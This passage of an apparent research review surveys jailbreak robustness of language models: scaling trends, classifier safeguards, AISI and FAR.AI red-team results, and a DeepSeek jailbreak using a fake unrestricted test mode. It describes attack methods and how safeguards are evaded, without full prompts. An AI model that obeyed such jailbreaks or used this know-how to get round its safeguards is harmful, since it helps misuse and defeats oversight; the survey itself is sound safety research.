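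These results apply most directly to the classifier safeguards around a chat model, which do much the same job as the classifiers in the study, and less directly to the chat model itself. A classifier never has to decode a cipher, stay in character or write a long answer, so the experiment leaves out the main ways a model's greater ability can help an attacker. All the attacks also added strings to the input, and none used persuasion or conversation.

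In the study's one test of chat models, which used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, GCG succeeded less often on each larger version of Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues think this is because these versions had received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. This explanation is reasonable, but Alibaba has not published how it trained each size, and the test covers only one model family and one kind of attack.

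### Small chat models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. It used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, one of which was simply asking the question plainly, and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models by size matches their order by attack success, from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). A positive number means that larger models were more vulnerable. For the average over all 12 methods, the correlation was +0.11, which is negligible. But it was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from hand-written jailbreaks, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds an optimised suffix to an elaborate hand-written prompt. Both methods use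 prompts that consist largely of meaningful instructions, which a very small model may be unable to follow.

The Qwen3 family shows how an average can hide opposite trends. The success rates were:

| Model | Plain question | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | AutoDAN | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 38.6% | 70.0% | 50.4% |
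| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 48.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 10.0% | 40.6% |

The 14B model was tested for comparison and is not in the main set of 59. It refused plain questions more often than the smaller versions, yet SimpleAdaptive worked on it almost every time. AutoDAN was less effective at 14B than on the smaller versions, so even attacks in meaningful language do not all become more effective as the target model grows.

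Similarly, models with greater general ability, as measured by MMLU, were less likely to answer plain harmful questions (a correlation of −0.71) but more vulnerable to Crescendo (+0.54). Wang and colleagues found that the model families most resistant to complicated attacks also gave the least relevant answers to them. Much of their apparent safety came from not understanding the prompts, as it did for GPT-3.5 with ciphers.

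Some of the 59 models are closely related, so they don't provide 59 independent tests of size. Seven are versions of TinyLlama with the same 1.1 billion parameters, yet their average success rates range from 25.7% to 58.8%, a spread that size can't explain. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their analysis is observational, because public models of different sizes often differ in other, undisclosed ways.

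A rank correlation can detect only a trend that consistently rises or falls. *JailBound* (2026) reports that middle-sized models were the most vulnerable in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series. This pattern can produce a correlation near zero even if size matters a good deal. It could arise if the smallest models fail to follow an attack and the largest ones recognise it, though nobody has shown that this was the cause.

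### Seven models in October 2026

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a comparison from October 2026 that they revised in November, got a much larger correlation from far fewer models. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models from five developers:

| Model | Parameters | Fully or partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
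| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% |

The correlation between model size and the rate of fully or partly harmful answers was −0.64, so larger models tended to resist better. The p-value was 0.12, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time if size had no connection with attack success. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness.

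That is true of their test, but it is not evidence that size makes no difference. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.79 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. A rough 95% confidence interval around −0.64 runs from about −0.94 to +0.2, so the effect of size could be anything from very protective to slightly harmful. The same correlation among 20 models would have been clearly significant.

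Testing more prompts per model would not solve this, because the number of models limits the test. The models also span less than a fivefold range of sizes and come from developers with different training methods. Mistral's 62% probably reflects its light safety training more than its size, since Qwen2.5 also has 7 billion parameters and scored 29.2%.

The result also depends on the scoring. If only fully harmful answers count, the same table gives a correlation of about +0.3, with larger models more vulnerable. This figure is no more reliable than the first, since it is based on one to 22 answers per model. The judge was Phi-4, which was also one of the targets, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked its scores against human labels.

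Young found a correlation of −0.12 between model size and attack success in the ten-model TEMPEST replication, with a p-value of 0.74. Ten models is also too small a sample, but it included some of the largest open-weight models of 2025.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Many attacks use one language model to break another, so their success depends on both models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models with their refusal training removed so that they would cooperate. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion method, each with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

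Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded it.

They therefore modelled success using the gap between the two scores:

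gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a one-point change there counts for more. The constant k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Across most of the targets, the median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give a success rate of about 31% when the two models have the same score.

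Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3, were exceptions to the general trend. They were much more robust than their scores predicted, even against far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again, so a developer's models can apparently become less robust between generations even as they become more capable.

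The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. All the attackers faced the same targets, and none could refuse to take part. But the most capable targets were recent closed models whose developers had probably also spent the most on safety, which may explain some of the sharp drop. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for the closed reasoning models well, which suggests that capability plays some part but can't show how much.

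### Old attacks with their old attackers

These results matter for anyone who reruns an automated attack from 2023. Researchers often chose Vicuna-13B or Mixtral-8x7B as the attacker because neither had much safety training to interfere with the attack. Both are now much weaker than the models under test.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker and target both scored 30% on MMLU-Pro when the attack came out. The median curve predicts a success rate of 31%. If a researcher later runs the same attack, with the same attacker, on a target that scores 80%, the predicted rate falls to about 1%. With a newer attacker that scores 70%, it would be about 15%. The new target is harder to break, but re-testing with the old attacker would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

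Re-testing with the original attacker model shows only whether the attack works exactly as published. To find out whether the procedure still works, researchers need to replace the attacker with a current model. Reusing saved prompts, as *JailMeter* apparently did, is an even weaker test of the procedure.

The choice of attacker can also distort comparisons between methods. When Panfilov and colleagues gave each method the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP. They attribute its original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. The judge that guides the search mattered much less. Changing it while keeping the same attacker hardly affected the share of requests broken within 25 attempts, so a research team with a limited budget should spend it on the attacker.

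General capability is only a stand-in for skill at jailbreaking. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI aims to train a dedicated attacker that can break models it has not attacked before, and such a model might do much better than its exam scores suggest. People are another exception. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them, but note that people, unlike the four automated methods, carry what they learn from one attack to the next.

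### What rises together with size

Comparisons of public models mix up at least four factors that have tended to rise together: parameter count, general capability, release date and the developer's spending on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a rank correlation of 96.5% between the computing power used to train base models and their general capability. Scores on jailbreak tests correlated much more weakly with both. When two possible causes are this closely correlated, statistical adjustment can't reliably show which of them made a model safer.

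Larger, more capable models do not always resist attacks much better. In a 2025 competition to make AI agents break their rules, GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o, although it was more capable and about ten times larger, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Newer models are not always more robust either. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the newest of three Claude models, Fable 5.1, was the least robust. TAP and a persuasion attack together succeeded 8.19% of the time on Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% on its predecessor, Fable 5, and 5.76% on Opus 4.8.

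The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness to attacks from the 2025 competition (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks investment in safeguards matters most. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, capability explained 83% of the variation in the targets' robustness.

The two figures come from different kinds of tests, so they conflict less than they appear to. Panfilov and colleagues left the four unusual Llama models out of their calculation and used language models as attackers, which were less capable than the best targets. In the competition, the attackers were skilled people. Many of their attacks were also prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, so they tested more than refusal training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt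 Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition on hidden instructions, which again found only a weak link between capability and resistance across 13 frontier models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind of attack, 26.3% of attacks succeeded on GPT-5 but only 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Spending on safety is the hardest of the four to study because developers rarely disclose it. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure a target's defences by the computing power spent on its safety training, but had to use an exam score instead.

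### How to separate the causes

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested one model, o1-preview, and varied only how much it reasoned before answering. Forty people attacked it at five levels of reasoning, in random order and without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest level. Its size, release date and safety training stayed the same, so none of them can explain the difference.

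Wang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of safety training by comparing three models with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained to imitate models from the same family. Jailbreaks had an average success rate of 28.9% against the ordinary version, and 6.7% and 1.6% against the two whose training examples included reasoning about safety. Size cannot explain the gap because all three models were the same size, though they may have differed in ways other than safety training.

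A fuller study would train a family of models from scratch on the same pretraining data. It might use four sizes, with three amounts of safety training for each. To vary capability without changing size, the researchers could save copies of each model at several points in pretraining and give all the copies the same safety training. Release date has no effect of its own, but developers of later models have seen more published attacks. Testing every model with both old attacks and new, unpublished ones would show how much that knowledge helps.

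The researchers would also need attackers of several strengths, a judge checked against human labels, and a separate test of whether each model understood the attack. Without that test, they would again mistake a small model's confusion for safety.

Researchers comparing models of different sizes after the same safety training would have to decide what "the same" means. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers needed fewer adversarial examples but more computing power to become as robust as smaller ones. If that also holds for chat models, larger ones would look better in a study that gave every model the same number of examples, and worse in one that gave every model the same computing budget. University researchers could run such a study on models with a few billion parameters, but only the developers of frontier models could afford to run it at that scale.

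## Safeguards of frontier systems under professional attack

The broadest claim from the early research is that every model can be jailbroken. This can mean that some jailbreak exists for every model, which no failed attack can disprove, or that anyone can find one easily, which the success rates of 2023 seemed to show. Tests on guarded systems from 2025 and 2026 support the claim that jailbreaks exist, but finding one has become much harder on the best-defended systems.

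### How classifier safeguards work

One classifier can read the user's message before the model answers, and another can read the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. An attacker then has to beat both the model and the classifiers:

P(harmful answer gets out) = P(model complies) × P(classifiers miss it, given that the model complies)

If the model complies with 80% of attacks and the classifiers miss 5% of the resulting answers, 4% of attacks succeed. An attacker can raise the classifiers' miss rate by disguising the answer, for example in a cipher, so a rate measured on old attacks may not hold for new ones.

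Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, are a well-documented example of such safeguards. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. A language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. Human attackers were harder to stop. In a public challenge that February, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

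The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps to catch answers that look harmless on their own. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Some classifiers use internal representations that the model computes anyway. Anthropic reported that this design needed a fortieth of the computing power of its baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Such small rates matter because nearly all users are harmless. In a million ordinary requests, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals, compared with 500 at 0.05%.

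OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then reasons about whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules and blocks it if so. On Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity during an answer. If they detect a likely problem, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether it can continue.

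On deliberately difficult examples, the system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber safeguards also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax was almost zero. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further fixes it never succeeded. That result shows that OpenAI fixed a known attack, but it is little evidence of how well the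 safeguards stop attacks OpenAI had not found.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked systems from most of the leading developers, often before release. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, summarised two years of them in a talk in December 2025. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, used the time his team needed to find a universal jailbreak as a rough measure of difficulty:

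| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The team had broken every model it had tried, but the time it needed rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes for the earlier model to seven hours for the later one. Part of the increase is because the team already knew a public attack that worked on the earlier model, while the later one required new work. The need for new work is still an improvement in security, because people without the team's skills can also use a public attack.

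Davies, like the institute's trends report, credits companies' investment in safeguards far more than greater capability. The comparison between requests about biological weapons and other requests to the same model supports this well. One kind of request took about 30 times as long to jailbreak, although the model was equally capable in both cases. A developer's decision to protect one subject more heavily can explain that difference, unlike capability alone.

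OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. Without its surrounding safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. On one set of severe biology requests, 94.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI regards its jailbreak evaluation as only a rough guide, but neither result suggests that the newer model had become much safer by itself.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, describes the same overall pattern. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding them was taking experts longer for certain models and categories of request. Two months later, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems.

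The 2026 results do not show attack times continuing to rise. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which was released in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

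AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without losing ability. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks AISI found by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

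These times are not directly comparable with the earlier seven hours. At least some of the earlier tests covered biology, while these covered cybersecurity. AISI's testers also had unusual access to GPT-5.6 and could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' decisions as they happened, whereas an outside attacker sees only whether an answer arrives. The testers had also gained experience, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve. Attack times could therefore stay steady even as both attacks and defences improve.

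Emily Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds*, compare the findings with a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the other of the summer's two most heavily guarded releases. Researchers at Amazon found it within days of the model's release on June 9, 2026, and it also gave access to restricted cyber capabilities. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic disabled the model for all users because it could not verify their nationalities.

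### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested closed models from four companies under the same conditions (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources. They include role-play, false authority, ciphers and invented earlier turns. The team combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand.

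The team ran the attacks through the companies' APIs, so the providers' own filters could intervene. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team proceeded in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It advanced in a domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
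3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

This is a much higher standard than one harmful answer. A success also had to satisfy three automated checks, covering whether the answer complied, whether it addressed the original request, and whether it contained the expected harmful details. The results for the latest models were:

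| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, more than three-quarters of the combinations using the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. The expert had not tailored these attacks to any particular model. They mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random attacks, but much more reliably.

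The automated scoring probably did not create this gap. On 600 answers labelled by people, the automated judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be somewhat higher. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the instructions would work in practice, but this could hardly explain differences as large as 385 to zero.

The dollar figures are less reliable. They are based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. For Fable 5 and Sol, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because the team never found a jailbreak whose cost it could measure. Zero successes in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true rate of around three or four in 1,000. The bound also does not apply to other methods. A few hours of a specialist's time would normally cost far less than $14,000, although the specialist may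 have needed years to acquire the skill.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also slightly overstates the reach of the $58 attack on Grok by describing it as working across every domain. The technical paper counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain. The expert-chosen attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5, down from ten on Grok 4.3. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Davies also found that some subjects were guarded much better than others.

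### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that OpenAI published AISI's successes against it. The tests differed in nearly every respect:

| | Timm and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Week of July 13, after launch | Several rounds before the July 9 launch |
| Attacks | Fixed combinations, mostly of public techniques | Attacks developed over successive rounds of testing |
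| Access | Ordinary API | Added access to the safeguards' reasoning, rules and decisions |
| Tasks | Chat requests in five domains, some with scripted follow-ups | Cyber requests, including long agent tasks |
| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The most important difference is probably that FAR.AI used only static attacks. Its team left out methods that revise an attack based on the model's replies, because running them on every request would have been too expensive. AISI's testers could study why an attempt failed and change it. He and Li also re-tested four older attacks on Sol without redesigning them for it, and these nearly always failed. Sol therefore seems to resist known techniques well but remain vulnerable to skilled attackers who adapt.

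OpenAI's fixes may also have helped block FAR.AI's combinations. FAR.AI tested the launched system after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks reported by AISI and those found by four private testing organisations. But GPT-5.5 had already withstood the same combinations in the week of June 29, so the fixes specific to GPT-5.6 were evidently not needed to block them in this test.

The domain alone cannot explain the disagreement, because FAR.AI tested cyber requests too, but the type of cyber task might. A chat answer about an attack is shorter and perhaps easier for a filter to recognise than an agent's work on a large program, where many steps look like ordinary software maintenance. But a long task also gives the safeguards more chances to intervene. OpenAI argues that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each of dozens or hundreds of steps would soon find the task impractical. AISI's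 universal jailbreaks mattered because they removed the need for a new jailbreak at each step.

It is harder to know how much AISI's privileged access helped. Forlini and Kahn note that it probably shortened the work. The GAO's investigators also succeeded within hours without such access, but they did not have to find a universal jailbreak. To measure the effect of access, AISI could give one team full access to the safeguards and another only the public API, with the same time, number of requests and version of Sol. Running FAR.AI's fixed attacks on that version would provide a useful baseline.

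Together, the results give little support to classifying a frontier system as either safe or broken. Attacking Sol with a large collection of known methods took a lot of resources, but one of the most experienced teams in the field could still break it. The added difficulty is a valuable improvement for a company worried about casual misuse, while a government worried about a well-funded group would have to give AISI's result more weight.

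### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Developers don't always block even the attacks they could find on social media. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own API. It refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak. Someone had earlier shared a jailbreak for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, that used a fake unrestricted test mode. The same text worked unchanged on V4-Pro for 100% of the requests.

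Published jailbreak prompts usually stop working, but the DeepSeek prompt still worked after a change of model. Developers can safely train a model to reject every claim about a special mode, so this looks more like missing safety work than an unavoidable limit of refusal training.

The attack took about 15 minutes of effort and required control of only the user's message. A second attack, which invented a user with special authority, took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time, but it also required access to the system message, the instructions that a developer normally places before a conversation. Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

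Classifiers protect only the hosted version of an open-weight model, and the Kimi K3.1 Pro test in October showed that the model itself may offer little protection. Filtering the pretraining data may better protect downloaded copies. That month, AISI reported that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the protection would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

The claim that every model can be jailbroken is still easiest to support with open-weight models. Davies saw much less progress in safeguarding models whose weights attackers could change than in safeguarding closed ones. Averaging the two groups can hide both the improvement in guarded systems and the lack of improvement in others.

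### Break rates in November 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. It gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The attempts include both single prompts and conversations. For three models added in mid-November, the rates were:

| Target model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
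| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are lower than those in most early studies, even though the attacks are newer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident.

In Gray Swan's competition from November 16 to 27, people attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, a 0.3% success rate would give an attacker about a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

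A competition rate also averages over all participants, so it can be low when most are beginners, even if a few experts succeed regularly. AISI tests whether a skilled team can eventually find a method that works across a domain, so a model could do very well in Gray Swan's ranking and still fail AISI's test. The competition is better for comparing models, because many people attack all of them over the same period.

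The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, measures more than resistance to attack. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones on similar subjects, so a model cannot reach the top by refusing everything.

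The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so disputes about what a model should refuse should affect it less than they affected several early request lists. But a single score can fail to show whether a model lost points by helping an attacker or by refusing a harmless user, so readers interested in jailbreaks need the adversarial result separately.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without additional classifiers. The results fairly reflect what an attacker would face in each case, but they don't separate the effect of refusal training from that of other safeguards. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions of the test. For now, a good score is closer to FAR.AI's evidence about common techniques than to AISI's evidence about expert attackers.

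### Grading and reporting jailbreaks

Jailbreaks still turn up on guarded systems, so developers need to decide which ones to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has proposed a severity scale modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists three considerations: how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

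Such a scale could show differences that a success rate leaves out. The DeepSeek prompt was trivial to use and worked across many subjects. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 took expert work to find, but they gave access to much more advanced cyber capabilities. An attack that produces one offensive sentence might succeed more often than either of these and still deserve a much lower grade.

Grading helps only if developers hear about the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports such flaws, so he has first-hand knowledge of the problem and a stake in the solution.

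Fixes for reported jailbreaks can be as narrow as the 2023 patches against persona prompts. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Forlini and Kahn that patching AISI's findings blocked those particular attacks but not the whole category.

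## Choosing target models

Few researchers have the access or budget of the UK AI Security Institute or FAR.AI. Most test a few models that they can download or query cheaply, which limits what they can conclude.

### Which models researchers test

Xu and colleagues checked whether 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys covered different model sizes and versions. By their count, nine covered different sizes, 13 covered different versions and 14 covered neither. They warn that narrow coverage can make a benchmark's results outdated, since an attack may fail on the next version of the same model. Their own ten target models include two from 2023 and none from 2026, the year their survey appeared.

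Newer small models have partly replaced Vicuna and Llama 2 as targets, but they are often old too. *Diagnose Before You Refine*, an attack paper from October 2026, used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none released after 2024, and three low-cost closed models.

Research on language models in general has a similar lag. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles. The models' median age at online publication was 474 days. The share of publications that evaluated models at least a year old rose from 15.8% in 2023 to 76.1% in 2024, and was still 68.7% in 2026. The rise was partly because few chat models had reached that age in 2023. Jailbreak research may have a somewhat shorter lag, since much of it appears first as preprints. In 2023, the median model age was 142 days for preprints and 261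 days for journal articles.

Many researchers start with models that are already behind the frontier, so slow publication is only part of the problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. It found a median gap of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score on the index. Researchers who report the date may also choose better models, or errors in estimating the missing dates may have inflated the larger figure.

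A study of an old model can still be right about that model, but it misleads if it words its conclusion as if it described current models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative about what happened in a past experiment, and that a 20-day-old benchmark can already mislead if it makes a claim about "AI" in general.

### Why old small models persist

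Some experiments are impossible on a closed model. GCG needs gradients, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, could run it directly on only two of the seven models it attacked, Vicuna and Llama 2. Cost also matters. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a defence paper, chose Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3 partly because they were popular, cheap to train and convenient for repeating and comparing results.

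Researchers also want models that stay the same. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (May 2025) used fixed versions so that others could reproduce its tests. Its targets were a GPT-4 version from March 2024, a Claude 2 version from July 2023, Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B.

Researchers then keep using a model because earlier papers used it. *Auto-RT* (2025) picked Vicuna because it was widely used and Llama 2 because its developers had trained it thoroughly for safety. Each paper that makes such a choice adds results that later papers can compare with their own.

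Working code probably strengthens the habit of keeping a benchmark's default target models, because a team that finally gets a benchmark running has a good reason to leave them alone. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks, 12 of them about jailbreaks. Only 39% of the benchmarks, and a third of the jailbreak ones, ran without changes. Benchmarks with working code had significantly more citations per day than those with no public code, though this is only a correlation.

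Providers' rules also discourage tests on closed systems. Maple and colleagues left these systems out of the first full MLCommons benchmark because the terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. Using only open-weight models also let them control who kept copies of the test prompts.

### The case for small open models

When researchers can download a model, they can examine its internal representations, retrain it and change one factor at a time. The work on the refusal direction and on refusal in the first few tokens depended on this access, and outsiders could not have done it on GPT-4. Other teams can check the results years later on the same weights. Small open models are also worth testing because many people use them.

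Critics can reply that the results often fail to carry over. Suffixes built on small models transfer poorly to unrelated models, and *JailMeter* found that a small model may look safe because it cannot follow the attack. This is a serious objection to using a test on Vicuna to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol will behave, but a weaker one to studying how refusal works, provided the model studied has had real refusal training.

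The reasons for using a small open model rarely justify using an old one. Qwen3-8B costs about as much to run as Llama-2-7B and gives researchers the same access. The only reason to prefer Llama 2 is to compare results with earlier papers, and that comparison is weak if the judge, the requests or the number of attempts has changed. Even the same benchmark code may behave differently after repairs. When outdated calls to OpenAI's software library broke some of the benchmarks, the two people testing them for Chu and colleagues fixed the code in different ways. A team that wants to compare old and new models can run both in one study, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* did.

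### The case for current deployed systems

To measure what attackers can do now, a study has to test the systems they would attack, including the filters. Testing a downloaded model, for example, could not have shown that OpenAI's filters block many-shot prompts. Some attacks also work only on capable models, so a study of small models may miss the attacks that matter most on a frontier system, such as those that use ciphers or long agent tasks.

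The drawback of deployed systems is that they change and researchers can see little of how they work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers may not know which version of a closed model they attacked, because providers update models without announcing it. Researchers also have to study the whole system, including any hidden filters, and often cannot tell which part stopped an attack. Using a dated model version helps, but the provider can still change the filters around it or withdraw that version.

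Large open-weight models are a useful compromise because they are closer to the frontier than an 8-billion-parameter model and researchers can keep an unchanged copy. But they are expensive to run, so many teams rent access and face some of the same problems as with closed models. Maple and colleagues, for example, lost two of their ten chosen models when their host, Together AI, changed what it offered.

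### Problems that a better target does not solve

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier attacks on image classifiers. In a typical image experiment, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier chose the wrong label. Teams were therefore working on the same well-defined problem, and they could use gradients to search for the worst possible change, but they still made slow progress.

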